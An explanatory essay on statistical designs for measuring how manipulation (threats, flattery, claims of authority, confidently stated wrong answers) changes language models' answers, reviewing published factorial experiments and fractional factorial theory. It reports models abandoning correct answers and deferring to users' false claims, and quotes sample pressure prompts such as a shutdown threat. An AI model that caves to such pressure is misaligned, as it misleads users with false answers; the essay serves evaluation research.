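# Statistical design for measuring how manipulation changes a language model's answers on a limited budget

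## What is being estimated, and what a complete grid costs

A manipulation test asks a language model the same questions with and without pressure in the prompt, and compares the answers. The pressure may be flattery, a threat, a claim of authority, or a wrong answer that the user states with confidence. Evaluators run these tests because a model that answers a neutral user correctly can still change its answer when a user insists. Different kinds of pressure can also be combined, and each kind the evaluator adds doubles the number of combinations. Because every answer costs money, the evaluator needs a statistical design, which sets which questions to ask, under which combinations, and how often.

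Suppose an evaluator asks a model which planet has the shortest day, and the model correctly answers Jupiter. The evaluator then repeats the question, opening with "Get this wrong and I will have you shut down" and adding "I'm pretty sure it's Saturn." The model answers Saturn. This single exchange can't establish that the model caved to the threat. The model may have been unsure and would have answered Saturn if asked the neutral question a second time. The hint alone may have changed the answer. Or the model may give way to this particular threat on questions about planets, but rarely to other threats or on other topics.

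Telling these explanations apart takes more data, which the following terms describe. An *item* is one question or task. A *factor* is one feature of the prompt that the evaluator varies, here the threat (off or on) and the planted wrong answer (off or on). A *condition* is one combination of settings of all the factors, so two on/off factors give four conditions and five give 32. The *grid* crosses every item with every condition, and each entry in it is a *cell*. Models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A *repeat* is a further answer sampled for the same cell. A *wording* is one of several texts that could express the same factor; for example, "Your replacement is ready if you fail" is another way to word the threat.

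Variation between wordings is hard to separate from variation between repeated runs of the same wording unless the experiment includes both. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, paraphrases and other harmless changes to standard test questions and ran each version once. As they acknowledge, their measure of sensitivity to phrasing therefore also includes the model's randomness, which makes it an upper bound.

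*Susceptibility* is the change in a model's behaviour on the same items when the evaluator adds a manipulation. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) define their effects as the average difference between each item's outcome with a manipulative phrase and its outcome without it. Both conditions need the same items because, if the questions asked with a threat happened to be harder than the neutral ones, the measured change would partly reflect their difficulty. The net change can also understate how many answers changed. If, on 1,000 items, a threat turns 170 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, accuracy falls by 15 percentage points although 190 answers changed, and some of those 190 would have changed if the questions had simply been asked again without the threat.

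### Main effects and interactions

Here are made-up results for the threat and the planted answer, as the percentage of items that the model gets right:

| | No planted answer | Planted wrong answer | Effect of planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 90% | 50% | −40 points |
| Threat | 75% | 25% | −50 points |
| Effect of threat | −15 points | −25 points | |

The *main effect* of a factor is its effect averaged over the settings of the others. The threat's main effect is the average of −15 and −25, or −20 points, and the planted answer's is −45 points. The *interaction* is the amount by which one factor's effect depends on the setting of another. The threat lowers accuracy by 10 points more when the user has also planted a wrong answer, so the interaction is −10 points. Reading along the rows instead of down the columns gives the same number. Without an interaction, accuracy under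 both manipulations would be 90 − 15 − 40 = 35%, rather than the 25% in the table.

A main effect gives every setting equal weight because the grid does, but real users may choose some settings more often than others. If few people who threaten a model also plant a wrong answer, −15 describes the effect of threats in practice better than −20 does.

Many published regressions, including the one An and colleagues fit, code a factor as −1 when it is off and +1 when it is on. Under that coding, a main-effect coefficient is half the effect as defined here, or −10 for the threat, and the interaction coefficient is a quarter of the difference between differences, or −2.5.

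### The same table in log-odds

Percentages have a floor and a ceiling, so statisticians often work with *log-odds* instead: the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of a right answer. A model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and the logarithm of 9 is 2.20. Converting all four cells gives:

| | No planted answer | Planted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 2.20 | 0.00 |
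| Threat | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| Effect of threat | −1.10 | −1.10 |

The interaction disappears in log-odds, even though the model is the same in both tables. In both columns, the threat divides the odds of a right answer by three, which subtracts 1.10 from the log-odds. The reverse can also happen. If the bottom right cell were 35%, there would be no interaction in percentage points, but the threat would lower the log-odds by 1.10 without the planted answer and by 0.62 with it.

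*Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) calls an interaction *removable* when some change of scale makes the effects add. Its main example comes from a study of lung cancer. Compared with unexposed non-smokers, smokers had 21.7 times the risk, people exposed to asbestos 10.2 times, and people with both exposures 43.1 times. The joint figure would be about 221 if the effects multiplied and about 31 if they added. The same data therefore show a strong negative interaction on the multiplicative scale and no statistically clear interaction on the additive scale. A significance test doesn't settle which result to believe. In a simulation in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), two variables have additive effects on the logarithm of an outcome. Their interaction is significant for the raw outcome but absent for its logarithm.

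No change of scale can remove a reversal. For example, if the threat lowered accuracy on plain questions but raised it when the user had planted a wrong answer, every sensible scale would show an interaction. But Berrington de González and Cox warn against counting only reversals as real, because that would discard many interactions that matter.

The scale should depend on the question. In the lung cancer study, the question was whether asbestos workers needed a special programme to stop smoking. The answer depends on the number of extra cases, so the additive scale was the relevant one. An evaluator who wants to know how many more users will get wrong answers should likewise look at percentages. Log-odds are more useful for comparing models of different ability, because a two-point fall in accuracy triples the number of errors if it starts from 99% but raises it by only 5% if it starts from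 60%. It's safest to choose the scale before seeing the results and to report the percentages either way.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

Every figure in such a table is an estimate, and a fresh draw of questions and answers would give slightly different figures. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For a percentage from n independent answers it is √(p(1−p)/n), so 75% right out of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers. A 95% *confidence interval* usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 72% to 78%. If the evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the *coverage*, which falls below 95% when the formula's assumptions fail,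 for instance when someone counts four repeats on each of 250 items as 1,000 independent answers. The interval also does not account for systematic errors, such as a scoring rule that marks polite disagreement as agreement.

Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. With 1,000 independent answers in each cell of the made-up table, the standard error is about 1.3 points for the main effect of the threat and 2.7 for the interaction. The main effect is the average of two differences, so some of the noise cancels. The interaction is one difference minus the other, so its standard error is larger without this cancellation.

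### What an evaluator may want to know

"How manipulable is this model?" can mean several things, and a design that answers one of them cheaply may be useless for another.

The average effect of one factor is the easiest to estimate, because every cell in the grid contributes to it. Researchers can use it to test whether threats do more harm than flattery, or whether a new version of a model resists them better. Interactions are the next easiest, and they are used to test whether manipulations strengthen each other when combined.

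Some evaluators want the spread of scores over conditions. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines spread as the accuracy under the best prompt format minus the accuracy under the worst. Scores can spread out even when manipulation does almost no harm to the original score. Romanou and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B scored essentially no lower on its worst paraphrase of the questions than on the originals, on average over six benchmarks, yet its best and worst paraphrases lay 2.4 points apart.

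Others need the effect on each item, because an average can hide the problem of a model that keeps its answers on trivia but changes them on drug doses. Measuring this takes repeats, since one answer per cell can't distinguish the manipulation's effect from random variation in the model's answers. The scale matters here too. Suppose a model gets two items right 90% and 50% of the time, and a threat divides the odds of a correct answer by nine on each, leaving 50% and 10%. The effect on each item is −2.20 in log-odds, but averaging the percentages first (70% falling to 30%) gives −1.69. Both figures are correct, but the second measures the change in average accuracy, not the effect on each item.

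Another target is the worst condition, the combination of manipulations under which the model scores lowest. This is often what matters for safety, because a user who wants a bad answer will look for the combination that produces it, and a good average over 32 conditions won't stop them. The worst condition's score is much harder to estimate than a main effect, because it rests mainly on its own cells, while a main effect draws on all of them. Picking the lowest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the damage. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% under every one of 32 conditions, and an evaluator tests each condition on 100 fresh items. The lowest of the 32 scores will average roughly 60%, so the evaluator will report a weakness that doesn't exist.

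Running fewer conditions creates the opposite error. A random 16 of the 32 conditions will miss the true worst one 50% of the time. Sclar and colleagues likewise note that their sample of ten formats per task gives only a lower bound on the true spread. If the factors' effects add, an evaluator can predict the worst condition by combining all the harmful manipulations. That prediction is least reliable when manipulations interact, and those interactions are the reason to worry about a worst case.

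### The bill

The number of calls to the model is

items × conditions × repeats,

plus the calls to a *judge*, a second language model that scores the answers, wherever a simple program can't. Five on/off factors make 2⁵ = 32 conditions. With 1,000 items and 4 repeats, the complete grid takes 1,000 × 32 × 4 = 128,000 calls, and another 128,000 if a judge reads every answer once. A sixth factor doubles everything. So does running the whole grid in a second wording.

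Whether 128,000 calls is a lot depends on what a call involves. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) gives a total of $5.35 for 16,564 short calls to eight mostly small models. Agents, meaning models that work through a task over many steps with tools, are another matter. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. More recently, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) puts the mean cost of a run between $0.11 and $0.42, depending on the task. At those rates the example grid would cost:

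| Source of the price | Cost per answer or run | 128,000 of them |
|---|---|---|
| *The Paradox of Robustness* | $0.0003 | about $41 |
| *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* | $0.11 to $0.42 | about $14,000 to $54,000 |
| Kapoor and colleagues | $1.84 | about $236,000 |

An evaluator with multiple-choice questions and a cheap model should probably run the whole grid. More sophisticated designs are worthwhile when the evaluation involves agents or expensive models, or when people have to check the scoring.

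The judge model can be a minor expense or the largest one. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) breaks down the costs of PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The runs cost about $8,000 with one of OpenAI's older agents, and grading them with a small judge model adds $1,320. A stronger judge would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in all, which is about twice the cost of the runs.

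An evaluator can reduce the cost of a fully crossed grid by using fewer items, conditions, repeats or wordings. Halving any one of these halves the number of calls, but the losses differ. With fewer items, every estimate is less informative about questions outside the test. Dropping conditions can leave two effects *aliased*, meaning they can't be separated using the remaining data. Fractional factorial designs choose the conditions so that this happens only to effects the evaluator is willing to give up. Cutting repeats makes it harder to distinguish a real change in the model's answer to a single item from random variation, though it may do little harm to an average over many items. An evaluator who keeps only one wording per factor may measure the effect of one threatening sentence very precisely, for example, but learn little about threats in general.

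## Experiments that ran every combination of manipulations

A reduced design saves money by assuming that some effects are too small to matter. Researchers can rarely check that assumption with the data they collect, because they skipped the conditions that would reveal a mistake. The few teams that have run every combination can show whether a handful of effects account for most of the change in a model's behaviour, and how much the effect of one manipulation depends on the others.

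### Five factors and 32 conditions

An and colleagues crossed five factors with two settings each. One factor is in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Its truth-oriented version tells the model to put accuracy first, and its appeasing version tells it to keep the user satisfied. The other four factors switch a kind of pressure on or off in the user's message:

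- *Directive control*: the user demands obedience.
- *Personal derogation*: the user suggests that failing to give the desired answer would prove the model incompetent.
- *Conditional approval*: the user promises trust and continued use in return for the preferred answer.
- *Reality denial*: the user tells the model to leave out contradicting facts and to treat the user's account as true.

The items are the roughly 30,000 multiple-choice questions in MMLU and CMMLU, an English and a Chinese test of general knowledge. Asking each question once under each of the 32 conditions takes about 960,000 prompts per model, or nearly 5.8 million for all six models. The models, since replaced by newer ones, are the closed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max and three sizes of the open Qwen3.

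The study has two outcomes. *Factuality* is whether the model picks the right option, which a program can check. *Deference* is whether the model gives in to a wrong option that the user has named. Measuring deference requires a judge model and another 960,000 calls. The paper does not make clear whether the factuality prompts also contain the wrong option. If they don't, the number of prompts doubles.

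For each model and outcome, An and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds = β₀ + β_S·S + Σ β_k·D_k + Σ β_Sk·S·D_k

Here S is −1 for the truth-oriented system prompt and +1 for the appeasing one, and D_k is −1 when pressure k is off and +1 when it is on. The coefficient β_Sk measures how the effect of pressure k depends on the system prompt. The standard errors are clustered by item, which allows for correlation among the 32 answers to the same question.

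### Reading the coefficients

Under this coding, a coefficient is half of a factor's effect on the log-odds, so switching on a factor with coefficient b multiplies the odds by e^(2b). GPT-5's deference coefficient for reality denial is 2.3446, so reality denial multiplies its odds of deferring by e^4.6892, or about 109. How much more often it defers depends on its starting rate. If it deferred 1% of the time without reality denial, it would defer about 52% of the time with it, and if it started at 10%, it would reach about 92%. The published tables contain neither the intercepts nor the rates in each condition, so readers can't work out the actual rates.

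The same conversion gives these multipliers for all the deference coefficients. Values below 1 mean the factor made the model give in less, and "ns" marks effects not significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Appeasing system prompt | Directive control | Personal derogation | Conditional approval | Reality denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 109 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.55 | 0.91 ns | 0.62 | 1.2 ns |
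| Qwen3-Max | 2.0 ns | 0.58 | 0.73 ns | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 ns | 1.2 ns | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.88 ns | 0.88 ns | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 ns | 1.1 ns | 4.9 |

In all three open models, the system prompt and reality denial account for most of the effect, directive control adds some, and the other two pressures add almost nothing. An evaluator who knew this in advance could drop those two pressures and lose little information. But dropping them would be a mistake for GPT-5, which responds to every factor, and for Qwen3-Max, whose largest significant effect comes from conditional approval.

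Directive control makes four of the models give in more, but roughly halves the odds of deference in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. A domineering user also affects factuality in opposite directions, multiplying Gemini's odds of a right answer by 2.2 and dividing those of Qwen3-8B by 2.3. An and colleagues suggest that a firm tone makes some models follow the required answer format more strictly. This is plausible, because their program counts any reply without a valid option as wrong. Part of the "factuality" effect would then be due to formatting.

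### How the system prompt changes the effect of pressure

Reality denial has large effects on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their direction depends on the system prompt. The main-effect coefficient is 0.1030 and the interaction coefficient is −0.5366. Under the truth-oriented prompt, the multiplier is therefore e^(2×(0.1030+0.5366)), or 3.6. Under the appeasing prompt, it is e^(2×(0.1030−0.5366)), or 0.42. The main effect averages the two on the log scale, which gives a multiplier of 1.2 that isn't significant. Qwen3-Max behaves similarly, with multipliers of 5.1 and 0.53.

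For these two models, the estimated effect of the pressure changes direction with the system prompt, which no change of scale could undo. This goes further than the damping that An and colleagues describe. Which pressure is the most reliable also depends on the system prompt. With the truth-oriented prompt, reality denial raises the odds of deference in all six models, by a factor of at least 2.6.

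For the open models, the interactions for deference are close to zero, which An and colleagues call near-additive behaviour. The effects on factuality are less additive. Reality denial cuts Qwen3-14B's odds of a right answer by about 27% under the truth-oriented prompt and by 80% under the appeasing one.

### What the regression leaves out

The 32 conditions are enough to estimate 32 coefficients, but the regression has only ten. Six of the 22 omitted coefficients are for interactions between pairs of pressures, such as derogation with reality denial. Because the grid is balanced, omitting them has little effect on the main-effect estimates. But without them, the regression treats each pressure as multiplying the odds by the same factor whichever other pressures are present. For GPT-5, the four pressures together are predicted to multiply the odds by about 16,500, averaging over the two system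 prompts. The grid includes prompts with all four pressures, so An and colleagues could check this prediction without any more model calls. They don't report doing so, so it remains open whether pressures reinforce each other, even in the dataset best suited to testing this.

Each pressure also has only one wording, and the one for reality denial is unusual because it contains an explicit instruction to answer as if the user's account were correct. When the user has also named a wrong option, that is close to an instruction to choose it, so some of GPT-5's factor of 109 may reflect how well it follows instructions.

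With a single answer per cell, the grid also can't show how much the answer to any one item varies by chance. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) instead ran every combination of four instructions and four summaries of statistical results 30 times, for 480 responses. That gives a precise estimate of how one model treats those four summaries, but a poor basis for generalising to other summaries.

The published significance levels are hard to reconcile with 30,000 items. Qwen3-32B's factuality coefficient for conditional approval is −0.1031, significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level, so its standard error must be at least 0.04. If the model answers about 80% of 30,000 items correctly, the standard error should not exceed about 0.015, even with the strongest possible clustering by item. The regressions probably used a few thousand items at most, and perhaps far fewer. GPT-5's factor of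 109 is therefore uncertain as well. The table's only measure of its precision is a significance level, which implies only that the lower end of the 95% interval is above roughly 7.

In An and colleagues' table, GPT-5, a closed model, has the largest deference coefficient for all five factors. This contradicts the claim in their introduction that open models are more susceptible than closed ones, and they later acknowledge that closed models are not uniformly harder to steer. The comparison is also weak because the three open models belong to one family.

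### Five pressures in two settings

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, compared kinds of pressure instead of combining them. They used 462 questions about images, including clock faces, pathology slides and mathematical figures, and five models. They first asked each question without pressure and kept only those that the model answered correctly, which left between 214 and 308 per model. The user then asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways:

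- *Statement* simply gives the wrong answer.
- *Belief* presents it as the user's opinion.
- *Conviction* adds that the user is absolutely convinced.
- *Authority* adds that the user is an expert.
- *Social* adds that everyone the user has consulted agrees.

The team tested each pressure in a single-turn setting, where it came in the same message as the question, and a multi-turn setting, where it came after the model had already answered. They ran all ten combinations of the five pressures and two settings on every model. No prompt contained two pressures, so this design can measure how a pressure interacts with the setting, but not the effect of combining pressures.

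The table below shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the five models. The last column comes from a smaller follow-up test with four wordings of each pressure.

| Pressure | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Single-turn, four wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 57.9% | 51.7% | 60.4% |
| Authority | 45.1% | 34.8% | 46.1% |
| Social | 39.8% | 41.3% | 34.2% |
| Belief | 30.2% | 32.6% | 27.8% |
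| Conviction | 24.0% | 23.8% | 32.7% |

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) provides a likely explanation for why the plainest pressure works best. On open-ended questions, models revised 75.4% of their answers after seeing a wrong answer with no named source, 26.5 points more than when they were just asked again. Attributing the wrong answer to experts added only 2.1 points. Expert attribution added about 13 points on multiple-choice questions, but most of that came from an introduction describing a panel of experts, and the label "expert" alone did little. If the wrong answer itself is what moves models, An and colleagues held the most powerful manipulation constant, because all their deference prompts contain a wrong answer.

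To compare the pressures, Islam and colleagues fitted a mixed model, a regression that gives each item its own baseline log-odds. These baselines vary so much that an item one standard deviation above the average has about five times the average item's odds of producing a capitulation. The model's odds ratios compare conditions on the same item and tend to be larger than those from a regression that averages over items, so they aren't directly comparable with the multipliers for GPT-5 and the Qwen models.

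The ranking of the pressures depends on the setting. A statistical model fits significantly better when each pressure's effect can differ between settings (χ² = 53.5 on 4 degrees of freedom). The odds of capitulating in the reasoning that precedes the answer are 1.47 times as high under Authority as under Social in the single-turn setting, but 0.49 times as high in the multi-turn setting. Pooling the settings gives a ratio of 0.85, which is not significant, so an evaluator who looked only at main effects would conclude that the two pressures are about equally strong.

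Of the five models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly showed this reversal, following Authority more often in the single-turn setting (52% against 38%) and Social more often in the multi-turn setting (56% against 43%). Grok 4.2 followed both equally often in the single-turn setting (39%) but clearly followed Social more often in the multi-turn setting (14% against 1%). GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash followed Authority more often in both settings, although GPT-5.4 Mini's gap shrank from 12 points to 3. Mistral Small 4 followed Social more often in both. The mixed model has no term for interactions between pressure and language model, but the rates suggest that one should be included. For example, Conviction moved Mistral Small 4 on 53% of items in the single-turn setting and the other four models on 10% to 25%.

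The setting itself has no consistent effect either. Moving from single-turn to multi-turn raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's average rate from 40% to 51% and cut Grok 4.2's from 37% to 11%.

Because the items kept differed from model to model, Islam and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 126 usable items that all five models had answered correctly. The order of the pressures stayed the same in both settings, but the rates fell by as much as 22.5 points. The choice of items seems to affect which pressure is strongest much less than it affects the size of the effect.

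### How much depends on the wording

A ranking based on one sentence per pressure may only be a ranking of sentences. Islam and colleagues checked this by writing three more versions of each pressure and running all 20 texts in the single-turn setting, on up to 20 items per model and dataset. They then estimated how much the log-odds of adopting the wrong answer varied with each source:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation in log-odds |
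|---|---|
| Items | 2.26 |
| Models | 1.43 |
| Pressures | 0.94 |
| Wordings of the same pressure | 0.45 |

Pressures differed 2.1 times as much as wordings of the same pressure. This ratio is approximate because five pressures are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, but it supports the view that the categories capture real differences. Statement still ranked first and Authority second, and Social still ranked reliably above Belief.

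The order at the bottom of the ranking did not hold when the sentences were reworded. With the original sentences, Conviction was weaker than Belief, at 26% against 33%. All three new versions of Conviction were stronger than every new version of Belief, and the final analysis can't distinguish Conviction from either Belief or Social. Wording also mattered for the top-ranked manipulation, where "It's X" moved models on 47% of items and "The correct answer is X" on 68%. The team did not repeat the multi-turn setting with new wordings, so the reversal between Authority and Social has been tested with only one sentence for each.

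A standard deviation of 0.45 is large enough to mislead a study that uses one wording per pressure. If two pressures are equally strong and each has one randomly chosen wording, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.64 in log-odds. A difference of that size would make one pressure appear to multiply the odds by nearly twice as much as the other. The texts that An and colleagues used may vary by a different amount, but if they vary as much, the choice of text alone typically moves a coefficient by about 0.22. Of the 24 deference coefficients for pressures, 16 are smaller than twice that, though GPT-5's coefficient for reality denial is larger. The reversal in directive control between models is real for the text An and colleagues used, but other domineering texts might not produce it.

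Even 0.45 may be too low, because the new versions were close paraphrases by the same team. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) reports a harder test, with 12 pressure texts by two people who worked independently and finished before seeing any responses. Compared with the study's standard text, the new ones lowered the measured rate of collapse under pressure by an average of 13 points in one small model, 22 in another and 29 in a third. Each figure rests on only 23 to 37 questions, but both writers' texts lowered the rate in all three models. The standard text was unusually strong, which adding more questions would not have revealed.

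A study can cover several wordings without multiplying the number of queries. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) has 13 pressure conditions. One only repeats the wrong answer, and the other 12 add an opening sentence that comes in three wordings. The study assigns each item one of the three in advance and uses the same assignment for every model. The average over items then covers all three wordings with as many queries as one wording would need. The study also includes a "stacked" condition that joins a claim of authority to a false dilemma, a rare case of researchers deliberately combining two pressures.

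### Grids of harmless changes

Experiments with larger grids have tested changes that are not meant to manipulate anything, such as typos, paraphrases and formatting. Their results seem to conflict on whether such changes matter.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested all 24 combinations of two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise and two sampling temperatures. It ran each combination on 100 items from each of six datasets with nine open models, for 129,600 calls. No factor explained more than about 0.5% of the variance in the answers, and the paper concludes that the changes act as arbitrary noise.

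That percentage makes the effect sound smaller than it is, because individual answers are either right or wrong and most of their variance remains even when a factor has a substantial effect. On a test where models average 73%, a two-level factor that moves accuracy by six points explains less than 0.5% of the variance. A threat that lowered accuracy from 75% to 65% would explain about 1.2%. The analysis pools the nine models, so the effects of a change that helps some and hurts others would largely cancel out. The same might happen with directive control if someone pooled the models that An and colleagues tested. The tables list no interactions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to adversarial prompts or to changes that alter the meaning.

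*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) found nearly the opposite. It varied the prompt template, sampling settings, number of worked examples and scoring method for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on five alignment-related benchmarks. Some settings can't occur together, which left 612 valid cells. Interactions accounted for 41% to 54% of the variance. On every benchmark, the ranking of at least one pair of models depended on the configuration. For one pair on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model that did better in most configurations did worse in 23 of the 48.

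Ashury-Tahan and colleagues analysed variation in single answers, most of which comes from differences between items. Li and colleagues analysed variation in average scores, where averaging has already removed those differences. The same effect can therefore account for a tiny share of the variation in single answers and a large share of the variation in average scores.

The interaction figure is also hard to interpret because each cell contributes only one score, so real interactions can't be distinguished from noise. The main part of the analysis has 108 scores per benchmark. Two-way interactions can account for up to 30 of the 107 independent differences among those scores, so they would absorb about 28% of the variance even if every score were random. A share of 41% to 54% therefore suggests that real interactions exist but overstates their size. Some of the disagreement between configurations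 also comes from the scoring method. Among the TruthfulQA configurations that score free-form answers, the minority share falls from 48% to 36%.

Brittlebench mainly measures the effects of single changes, because Romanou and colleagues applied most of their changes one at a time. These effects depend heavily on the model. Padding the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or blank lines lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score over six benchmarks by 21.6 points in the worst variant, and GPT-5's by only 0.8. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points but did not lower Llama 3.1 8B's. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes any swap between models, and because each version was run only once, some nearly tied models would have swapped by chance.

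They also split the variance in whether a model answers correctly into a part due to items and a part due to prompt versions. Suppose a model gets one item right in every version and another right in half of them. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from the difference between the items and 0.125 from the second item's results changing between versions, so prompt versions account for two thirds. Their share was about half for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures include random variation in a model's answers to the same prompt, and they can be high even when the average score hardly changes between versions.

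Brittlebench tests combinations only once, by applying pairs of changes to Qwen3-8B on MMLU. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone. This doesn't establish an interaction, because two effects that simply add would also lower accuracy more together than either would alone. The order of the changes also affected the result. That is harder to explain by addition, but reversing the order can also produce a different text.

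### Whether few effects dominate and interactions can be ignored

The complete grids mostly support the assumption that a few effects dominate within a single model. Two of the five factors account for most of the deference in the open Qwen3 models, and one outweighs all the others in GPT-5. But the dominant factors differ between models, so a pilot study on one model is a poor guide to which factors to drop for another. Pooling models is also risky, because a pressure with strong but opposite effects in different models will appear to have little effect.

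Interactions between manipulations and context are too large to ignore. The system prompt reverses the effect of reality denial in two of the six models that An and colleagues tested, and the conversational setting changes whether Authority or Social ranks higher on average across the models that Islam and colleagues tested. An evaluator who saves money by testing only one system prompt can describe behaviour under that prompt, but has no good reason to expect the result to hold under another.

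It is not yet known whether interactions between pressures are small. No published analysis of these experiments tests this directly, even though the 32-condition grid contains the necessary data. This matters for reduced designs because the smallest ones leave some main effects aliased with interactions between pairs of factors, so an apparent effect of flattery could really come from a threat and a claim of authority reinforcing each other.

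## Fractional factorial designs: the theory of running only some combinations

A fractional factorial design runs only some of the possible combinations of conditions, chosen so that the effects of interest can be confused only with effects that are probably small. The theory comes from agriculture, where fertilisers, like prompt factors, can be combined in more ways than researchers can test. D. J. Finney introduced these designs in 1945, and *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) gave the theory most of its present form.

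### The case against one factor at a time

The simplest way to save money is to start from a neutral prompt and add one manipulation at a time. With five factors, this takes six conditions instead of 32, but it uses the calls inefficiently. *Complex Experiments* (Yates, 1935) explains why with a weighing problem.

Yates considers how to weigh seven light objects in eight weighings on a balance that needs a zero correction. The obvious method is to weigh each object alone, take one reading with the balance empty, and subtract that reading from the others. Each weight then depends on only two of the eight readings. Yates instead weighs the objects in groups, so that each object is on the balance in four weighings and off it in the other four. Every other object is present in two weighings of each set. The average reading with an object minus the average without it estimates its weight, because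 the other objects' weights and the zero error cancel. This estimate has half the standard error of the obvious method for the same number of weighings.

The same arithmetic applies to prompts. With a budget of 9,600 answers, varying one factor at a time leaves 1,600 for each of the six conditions, so each effect is a difference between two averages of 1,600 answers. Eight well-chosen conditions get 1,200 answers each, but each factor is on in four of them and off in the other four, so each average uses 4,800 answers. If the answers are equally noisy in every condition, the first method would need three times the budget to match the precision of the second. Giving the neutral prompt extra answers only reduces that to about 2.6 times.

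Varying one factor at a time also can't reveal interactions. For example, An and colleagues' regression coefficients for Qwen3-Max imply that, from a baseline of the truth-oriented system prompt with no pressure, switching to the appeasing prompt alone multiplies the odds of deference by about 20, and adding reality denial alone multiplies them by about 5. An evaluator who knew only these two figures would expect the two changes together to multiply the odds by about 100. The regression gives about 10, because reality denial makes this model defer less under the appeasing prompt.

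Yates describes a similar problem in a trial on peas. Nitrogen raised the total yield of six plots by 47.8 pounds when the soil got no potash, but by only 19.6 pounds when it did. An experimenter who tested nitrogen only on plots with potash would have dismissed it as nearly useless. The interaction was not statistically significant, so it may have been chance, but that experimenter could not have tested for it at all.

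Varying one factor at a time measures the effect of each manipulation in an otherwise neutral prompt. If users rarely combine manipulations, that may be the effect the evaluator wants to measure. This design is a bad choice mainly for evaluators who also care about combinations.

### How to build a fraction

The construction uses An and colleagues' −1/+1 coding. S is the system prompt, coded +1 when it is the appeasing one. D1 to D4 are directive control, personal derogation, conditional approval and reality denial, each coded +1 when on. Each condition is a row of five signs, and each factor is a column. An interaction's column is the product of its factors' columns, so S×D2 is +1 where S and D2 have the same sign and −1 where they differ. To estimate a coefficient, the evaluator multiplies each condition's log-odds by the sign in the relevant column and averages the results.

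The complete grid has 32 different columns: one of all +1s for the overall average, five for main effects, ten for two-factor interactions, ten for three-factor interactions, five for four-factor interactions and one for the five-factor interaction. With 32 conditions, the evaluator can estimate the average and every effect separately.

To halve the grid, the evaluator writes out the 16 combinations of S, D1, D2 and D3 and, instead of letting D4 vary freely, sets

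D4 = S·D1·D2·D3.

Any column multiplied by itself is a column of +1s, so multiplying both sides by D4 gives

1 = S·D1·D2·D3·D4.

This is the *defining relation* of the design, and it yields all the aliases. For example, multiplying it by S·D4 gives S·D4 = D1·D2·D3. In these 16 conditions, the interaction between the system prompt and reality denial has the same column as the three-factor interaction among the other pressures, so no analysis can separate them, and the data can only estimate their sum. Many texts, including NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, call such effects confounded.

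Smaller fractions need more than one equation, and their defining relation then includes the products of the equations as well. Box and Hunter call each product of factors in the defining relation a *word*. The number of factors in the shortest word is the *resolution*, which they write as a Roman numeral. It determines the worst mixing that can occur:

| Resolution | Main effects can be aliased with | Two-factor interactions can be aliased with |
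|---|---|---|
| III | two-factor interactions | main effects |
| IV | three-factor interactions | other two-factor interactions |
| V | four-factor interactions | three-factor interactions |

### Sixteen conditions

The half fraction's only word contains all five factors, so its resolution is V. If interactions between three or more factors are negligible, 16 conditions are enough to estimate the overall average, the five main effects and all ten two-factor interactions. These include the six interactions between pairs of pressures that An and colleagues' regression leaves out. With 1,000 items and 4 repeats, the half fraction needs 64,000 calls instead of 128,000.

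A half fraction needs at least five factors to keep two-factor interactions from being aliased with each other. With four factors, the defining relation has a four-letter word, so the two-factor interactions are aliased in pairs. For this reason, *Recent developments in the design of field experiments* (1946) describes fractions as of little use with fewer than five factors.

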